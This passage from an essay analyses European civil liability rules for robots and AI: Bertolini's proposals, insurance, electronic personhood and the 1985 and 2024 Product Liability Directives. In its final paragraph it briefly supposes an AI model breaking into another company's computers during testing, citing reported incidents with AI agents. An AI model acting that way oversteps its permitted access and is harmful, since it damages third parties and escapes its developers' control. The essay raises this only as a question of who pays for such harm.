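German law, as Bertolini and Riccaboni described it in 2020, lets the driver of an automated car look away from the road but requires them to stay ready to take over. Drivers who neglect this duty pay for the resulting accident. If the driver is not at fault, the owner pays and may then sue the maker. The law caps compensation at €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 focuses on insurance instead, as Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas explain in *Automated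 Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, so an injured cyclist's first claim may be against a different party there than in Germany. The British approach is closer to what Bertolini suggested in 2013. The EU has so far responded only indirectly, through the 2024 Directive and its AI Act, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel*.

### What insurers need to know

Compulsory insurance helps only if insurers are willing to sell it. In *On Robots and Insurance* (2016), Morachioli, Trieste and colleagues, including Bertolini, explain that insurers base a premium on how often accidents happen and how much each one costs. Insurers also need to know who would be liable, because otherwise it is unclear who should buy the policy.

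Insurers often lack data on the risks of new robots. In the summer of 2010, researchers tested DustCart, a robot that collected rubbish from 24 families and 10 businesses in the Italian village of Peccioli. Their institute bought extra cover from its usual insurer, but the price was not based on real data about the risk. Morachioli and colleagues consider this acceptable for a one-off test but unworkable for a product on general sale.

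If an accident costs €50,000 and one robot in 500 causes one each year, the expected annual cost is €100 per robot. If an insurer knows only that the rate is between one in 100 and one in 2,500, the expected cost could be anywhere from €20 to €500. The insurer may charge a price near the top of that range or refuse to sell. A law requiring insurance then keeps the robot off the market, which is why Morachioli and colleagues warn against relying on compulsory insurance alone.

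Tests on public roads can supply some of the missing data for cars. For prosthetic hands, only everyday use will produce reliable figures, so the hands have to reach the market before insurers can price the risk. This is another argument for a public fund, at least in the early years. For robot vacuum cleaners, the group found no special insurance requirements because the machines are small and their risks are easy to identify, though it noted a lack of long-term studies.

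The group also doubted part of Bertolini's 2013 proposal for cars. It saw no good reason to make the owner pay for insurance once a human can no longer intervene in the driving, since only the producer or designer then controls how the car behaves.

### Choosing among the tools

Bertolini discusses five alternatives to ordinary product liability in the 2013 article and the 2014 chapter.

| Tool | What the victim has to prove | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
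|---|---|---|---|
| Damages cap | Everything they must prove now | The maker up to the limit, the victim above it | A high cap changes little, and a low one leaves victims short |
| Exemption for the maker | No claim against the maker is possible | The victim, unless another scheme pays | It provides no compensation by itself |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | Policyholders, through premiums | Insurers may lack data |
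| No-fault scheme | That the accident involved the machine | Whoever pays into the fund | Awards are lower, and people may take less care |
| Legal personhood | Whatever rule applies to the robot | Whoever funds the robot, and the victim once the money runs out | Insurance or a cap can achieve much the same |

Article 16 of the 1985 Directive already let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, but the cap could not be lower than 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. A cap that high does little to protect a small company making prosthetic hands. A lower one would help the company but leave victims without full compensation after a serious accident. Sousa Antunes, whom Gallese cites in a discussion of a later European proposal, suggests limits that rise with the number of people harmed.

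Bertolini's evidence that exempting manufacturers from liability need not make products more dangerous comes from American aviation. A 1994 act protected makers of general aviation aircraft, mostly small private planes, from claims over aircraft at least 18 years old. The 2015 article cites a study by Helland and Tabarrok that found accidents then declined. This is weak support for exempting new robots, because the aircraft makers still faced ordinary liability for each plane's first 18 years and so had the usual reasons to design it well.

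In *Open Robotics* (2011), the American law professor Ryan Calo proposed a narrower protection, which would give robot makers limited immunity when people misuse their products, to encourage robots with an open design. Bertolini broadly agrees, but he would examine each kind of robot first, and he doubts that a solution for aviation suits the whole robot industry.

### Why legal personhood is mainly a cap

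Bertolini's objection to making robots legal persons for convenience is that somebody still has to supply the robot's money.

Suppose the law makes a care robot a legal person, its owner gives it €100,000, and nobody else is liable for what it does. The robot has no other money. It knocks over a visitor, whose injuries cost €250,000. She collects €100,000, all of which came from the owner, and pays the other €150,000 herself. A law that capped the owner's liability at €100,000 would have the same result.

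The robot could instead charge for its work and save the money to cover accidents. That money would come from its users, and Bertolini points out that a no-fault scheme could collect the same money from them. The scheme would also use it better by pooling it. If 1,000 users each paid an extra €250 a year, a common fund would hold €250,000 after a year and could compensate the visitor in full, whereas separate accounts would hold only €250 per robot, which is almost useless to her.

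Legal personhood for a robot could even make its funder worse off. It makes little sense to ask whether a machine was careless, so lawmakers would probably make the robot liable for all the harm it causes. The person who put up the robot's €100,000 would then have none of the ways to avoid liability that a manufacturer has today.

Bertolini still sees some uses for personhood. A register could show whom a software agent represents and how much it may spend, which would help people who make contracts with it. In the 2014 chapter he also suggests personhood for some care robots. Investors could hold shares in a robot and receive part of its earnings, while the rest would pay for any damage. But he adds that insurance could achieve some of these results.

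### The dispute over "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that listed several options for the European Commission to study. One was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and that company law was a poor model because a company always has people who represent and direct it.

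Bertolini published his position paper a year before the letter. He too rejected the idea that robots are persons by nature, but he read the resolution as proposing something "purely functional", a way to register, insure and manage certain devices, especially software without a body. On that reading, both supporters and opponents should judge the proposal by its practical effects. Robots' limited abilities don't matter, because a company can be a legal person without having a mind.

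The experts' argument about company law is stronger, but a robot could also have people behind it, with an owner to fund it and a person to represent it. The Parliament encouraged the misunderstanding by singling out the most sophisticated robots. If the purpose is only to set money aside for victims, sophistication is irrelevant, and a robot lawnmower could hold a fund just as well. Electronic personhood is also a poor way to compensate victims, because a shared fund or an insurer can pool money that separate robots would hold in small amounts.

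### The cost of separate rules

Separate rules for each kind of machine make the law harder to predict and create disputes about which rule applies. An exoskeleton, for example, may help a paralysed person to walk or a warehouse worker to lift boxes. Bertolini's reasons for a no-fault scheme apply to the first use, but the manufacturer may sell the same device for both. In the 2015 article, Bertolini concentrates on restoring lost abilities and concedes that the line between restoring and enhancing them can be challenged. In 2017 he warned that a narrow legal definition of "robot" would lead to arguments about words. A narrow definition of "prosthesis" would cause the same problem.

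However, his method would produce few special rules, since ordinary product liability covers every machine that no legislature has singled out. The maker of a new gadget therefore knows which law applies on the day it goes on sale. Existing law already draws similar boundaries, with compulsory insurance for motor vehicles and, in Germany, separate liability rules for medicines. A single law for robots would also have to specify which machines count as robots, and Bertolini found no definition that could do so.

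Robots that do several jobs are harder to classify. A humanoid with a general-purpose model might vacuum the floor in the morning and lift its owner out of bed in the afternoon. Lawmakers could attach the special rule to the activity instead of the machine, as motor insurance covers a car on the road whoever is driving. This would be more difficult at home. If the robot tripped over the vacuum cleaner's cable while carrying its owner, a court would have to decide which activity caused the fall.

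Almost any manufacturer could also use Bertolini's criteria to argue for its own exemption, by calling its product socially valuable and its market small. A legislature that asks for a justification often has to rely on the industry's own figures. For prosthetic hands, it can at least check the number of amputees and read the disability convention. It has much less to check when a company says that nobody will build household robots unless the law protects their makers.

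## European product liability law in practice

Bertolini would leave most robots under ordinary product liability, so his case depends on how well that law works. In 2013 he thought its open-ended standards had "the necessary level of elasticity" for any robot then foreseeable, but he conceded in the same article that the rules are "ineffective in some cases". He noted that American critics complained of high litigation costs and excessive awards, while European critics pointed to how few cases courts decided under the 1985 Directive. He did not treat these weaknesses as a problem with robots, because they affect buyers of other faulty products, such as ladders, in the same way.

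Bertolini was much harsher about the 1985 Directive twelve years later. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, he calls it a failed transplant of American law and proposes a separate, much stricter rule for high-risk AI.

### The record of the 1985 Directive

Bertolini takes most of his figures from an evaluation that Ernst & Young and two other consultancies wrote for the European Commission in 2018. He reports that they found only 798 cases in 25 member states between about 2000 and 2016, or roughly two per country per year. American claimants bring tens of thousands of product liability cases a year. Where European courts applied the Directive, claimants won no more than about 60% of the time, mainly because they struggled to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A fifth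 of judgments about defective products rested on other rules, such as contract law or general tort law.

These figures are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because makers and insurers tend to settle claims they expect to lose, and settlements leave no judgments to count. Obvious cases therefore rarely reach a court, and a 60% win rate among the rest is a poor measure of how victims fare overall. The use of other rules isn't a sign of failure either, because the 1985 Directive left national contract and tort claims open, as does recital 9 of its successor, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), or "the 2024 Directive".

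Bertolini also knows of no case under the 1985 Directive about advanced technology such as AI. This finding matters more for the 2013 claim because courts decide what elastic standards require, and in 2013 he expected case law to clarify over time how safe a robot has to be. The standards may well have been elastic enough, but victims didn't bring the cases that would have let judges adapt them to such technology.

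Bertolini blames the cost of suing. If a robot mower wrecked garden furniture worth €2,000 and an expert who could explain the mower's software charged €6,000, nobody would sue. If the furniture were worth less than €500, the Directive would not cover it. American claimants can share such costs through class actions, and some can hope for damages well above their loss.

### Damage to the product itself

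The 1985 Directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, which is often the largest loss. In 2016 Italy's Court of Cassation ruled on a camper van that had caught fire. By Bertolini's account, the van had cost more than €70,000, but the court refused compensation for it, and the owner could at most recover the value of the belongings inside.

The Directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself. Bertolini expects this exclusion to matter more as machines become more automated, because the machine will often be the most valuable thing in the accident. If a car's self-driving function fails and the car hits a guard rail, the owner cannot claim for the car and so has little reason to sue its maker. Damage to the guard rail isn't covered either, because the Directive covers only property meant for private use. If nobody is hurt, the maker owes nothing under the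 Directive.

The exclusion exists because EU sales law already makes sellers liable to consumers for goods that do not work properly, so the car's owner may have a claim against the dealer. But the dealer did not write the software, and someone who bought the car second-hand from a neighbour has no such claim.

### Does liability make products safer?

The 1985 Directive aimed both to make companies careful and to compensate victims, and Bertolini considers these aims incompatible in a single rule. He argues that economic theory favours fault-based liability for the first and strict liability for the second. He would give up the first aim, because he thinks safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputations improve safety far more than lawsuits do. When the public learned that a design defect was behind two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, investors punished the company without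 waiting for a court ruling.

Bertolini's main evidence is the 1994 American law that shields makers of older light aircraft from claims. He writes that the number of accidents was "unaltered" twenty years later. But the study he cites, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), compared planes before and after the exemption applied to them and found that accidents declined, as Bertolini had correctly reported in 2015. Tabarrok explains the result in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), and puts the decline at about 13.6%. Owners retired older planes, flew less at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans.

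The study shows that pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer pass the cost of an accident to the maker. This is hard to reconcile with Bertolini's view that product liability has no measurable effect on safety. It also suggests that a scheme that pays people however carelessly they used a machine could make them less careful. Because the law covers only old planes, the study cannot show whether a maker who never faced claims would build worse planes.

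Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, studied the same industry and found a different danger, an ageing fleet. Liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90% and left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. The finding supports Bertolini's earlier fear that heavy liability would keep better prosthetic hands off the market. It is also a problem for his current support for stricter liability, although he expects his new rule to reduce litigation costs.

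Bertolini points out that Europeans sue far less than Americans, and that it is implausible that European products are safer by the same margin. But global companies often sell the same models on both sides of the Atlantic, so European buyers may be benefiting from American lawsuits.

### From flexibility to strict liability

If liability does little for safety, its remaining purpose is to compensate victims, which makes the development risk defence hard to justify. In 2013 Bertolini welcomed the defence because it helped make the law flexible. In 2025 he objects that it brings fault back into a rule that was supposed to work without it, since makers escape liability by showing that nobody could have asked more of them. Neither the maker nor the victim is to blame for a danger that no one could discover, but the maker earned money from the product and could have insured against the loss.

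He had made most of these observations in 2013, but he now gives compensation priority and so draws the opposite conclusion from them.

His 2020 study was written for the same committee and has the same title. According to the summary in the 2025 study, he had by then concluded that the 1985 Directive was ineffective for advanced technologies. He wanted separate strict liability rules that varied by technology, and not only according to risk. He based them on his risk management approach, under which the one party best placed to control a risk and insure against it is strictly liable, even if that party did not create the risk.

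Suppose a hospital's delivery robot knocks over a visitor, who loses €5,000 in wages. To win against the manufacturer, she would have to prove a defect, which might cost €50,000 in expert fees. Under the risk management approach, the hospital pays her because it chose the robot, supervises it and can insure it. A hospital chain that has paid 40 such visitors has lost €200,000, enough to make it worth hiring the experts and suing the manufacturer. Bertolini relies on these lawsuits to return the cost to whoever made the mistake.

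### A single operator for high-risk AI

The 2025 proposal builds on a regulation that the European Parliament drafted in October 2020. That draft would have imposed strict liability on the operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who control a risk connected with the system and benefit from its use. Bertolini keeps strict liability, with force majeure (an overwhelming outside event, such as an earthquake) as the only firm defence, though he would consider another for cases where the victim was totally reckless.

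Bertolini drops the Parliament's limits on compensation, which included €2 million for death or injury. Such a limit is needlessly high for a smart-home device and far too low for a crash with many victims. Owners could also claim for damage to the AI system itself, so the owner of a self-driving camper van could recover its price.

Bertolini's main change is to have a single defendant. The European Parliament would have let victims claim the full amount from any of several operators, who would then split it among themselves. Lawyers traditionally justify this with the case of two hunters who fire at the same moment, when one bullet hits a third man and nobody can tell whose it was. They reason that it is fair to make either hunter pay because both did the same dangerous thing.

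Bertolini thinks accidents with AI are seldom like this. When a driver with a bionic arm leaves the road, the cause may be his own mistake, a misreading of his nerve signals or poor maintenance of the arm. Some of the people he could sue may have played no part in the accident. Bertolini compares this to not knowing whether the man in the forest was shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch.

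Bertolini would identify the defendant using two definitions from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work, and a provider puts the system on the market under its own name. If a driverless taxi hit a cyclist, the taxi company would pay as the deployer. If the car were privately owned, the provider would pay, because the owner would not be using it professionally.

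Naming the provider as the only defendant tells the victim whom to sue, but she would still have to show that the AI system caused the harm. If the driver with the bionic arm simply took the bend too fast, the arm had nothing to do with the crash, and the proposal does not help a court find that out. It works best for machines that nobody else is controlling, such as the hospital's delivery robot. Where a human and a machine share control, which Bertolini describes as the difficult case, courts would still have to reconstruct the accident. Lawmakers could avoid this only by making the provider pay for every accident while the system is switched on.

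### Is "high-risk AI" too broad a category?

In 2013 Bertolini thought "robot" covered too many different machines to be the subject of a law. In 2025 he holds the same view of "artificial intelligence", which the AI Act defines so broadly that it could include a smart toothbrush. He still prefers to regulate one class of application at a time, but he accepts the high-risk category as a compromise because the AI Act already uses it and writing a separate law for each class takes longer.

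Bertolini acknowledges that lawmakers chose what counts as high-risk on political grounds, without measuring the danger, and that the systems they grouped together have little in common. Two similar industrial robots could be classified differently. He therefore wants an official procedure to certify in advance which systems are high-risk, and he opposes a second liability rule for the rest.

Certification would make the category clearer, but it would still fail Bertolini's own test. The AI Act sorts systems by the checks they need before sale, which has little to do with the size of their market or who can best insure them. For example, in 2013 he wanted to protect the maker of a prosthetic hand from strict liability, and in 2025 he still lists prosthetic limbs among the technologies the law should help to spread. If a bionic hand counted as high-risk, its provider would face unlimited strict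 liability with fewer defences than under the 1985 Directive. He could ask for an exception, but he would then be judging applications one at a time again.

### What the 2024 Directive changes

EU lawmakers chose instead to revise the old rule. The 2024 Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known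 public progress.

The 2024 Directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after the sale affects its safety. For example, a lift might gradually learn to close its doors too soon. If the maker still controls the lift, such as through software updates, it can no longer rely on the doors having been slow enough on the day of the sale.

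The Directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Under Article 9, a victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the maker refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It presumes the causal link if the defect typically causes that kind of damage. When technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. Someone injured by the lift might therefore win without expert evidence of what its neural network had learned.

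Much of the old law remains. The victim still has to prove the defect and the causal link unless a presumption applies. Damage to the defective product itself is still not covered, so the camper van's owner would lose again. The development risk defence also remains available, although states may depart from it. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

Bertolini thinks the presumptions are too vague. On the same facts, one judge might make a manufacturer pay on proof of little more than the damage, while another dismisses the claim, and this unpredictability makes the risk hard to insure. Draft national laws already partly support his view. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive does not expressly let them change the threshold.

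He also fears that makers will overwhelm victims with documents. Article 9 partly addresses this by allowing courts to order a maker to present its evidence in an understandable form.

His objection about diagnostic software is less convincing. He argues that software that overlooks a tumour on a scan performs badly but does not lack safety, so it may not be defective. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire also performs badly, and most people would call it unsafe because its purpose is to protect people. The same is true of software on which a patient's treatment depends. He is more convincing when he points out that the Directive covers products and not services, and that companies will offer much of AI as a service.

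Defenders of the reform see the remaining limits as part of a compromise. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers. On this view, the presumptions help victims who cannot obtain technical evidence, and a careful producer can still show that its product was safe. Bertolini acknowledges that the Commission repeatedly found even the old rules broadly adequate, and that the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner disagrees with him about the reform.

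Much of what Bertolini called elasticity in 2013 is the judicial discretion he now criticises. At the time, he preferred judgments made after the event to fixed standards, because judges could take account of technology that no legislature had foreseen. This also makes their judgments hard to predict. In his 2025 study, he accepts that general rules can adapt to new kinds of harm, but gives more weight to the uncertainty this creates for victims, companies and insurers.

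### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned to pair the 2024 Directive with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 to help victims who sue under national fault-based rules. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

Bertolini thought the proposal required victims to prove too much to obtain a presumption that the company could then rebut. In July 2025 he told the Parliament that adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because a weak European law would stand in the way of a better one. He wanted the proposal to impose strict liability for high-risk AI instead. Failing that, he would have accepted a single European fault-based rule for those systems. He warned that withdrawal would leave each country to write its own rules,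 as Germany had already done for automated driving.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, and does not give an injured person a right to damages. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Her comparison supports the 2024 Directive better than it supports new rules, because the Directive will treat defective software much as it treats a charger.

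Van Sparrentak also wants liability for harm during the development and testing of AI, where the 2024 Directive is less likely to help. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have made this a current issue. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test may never have been on the market, and the victim then has to rely on national law. Bertolini's proposal might cover the developer as a deployer, because the developer was using the system professionally, but only if the unfinished model already counted as high-risk.
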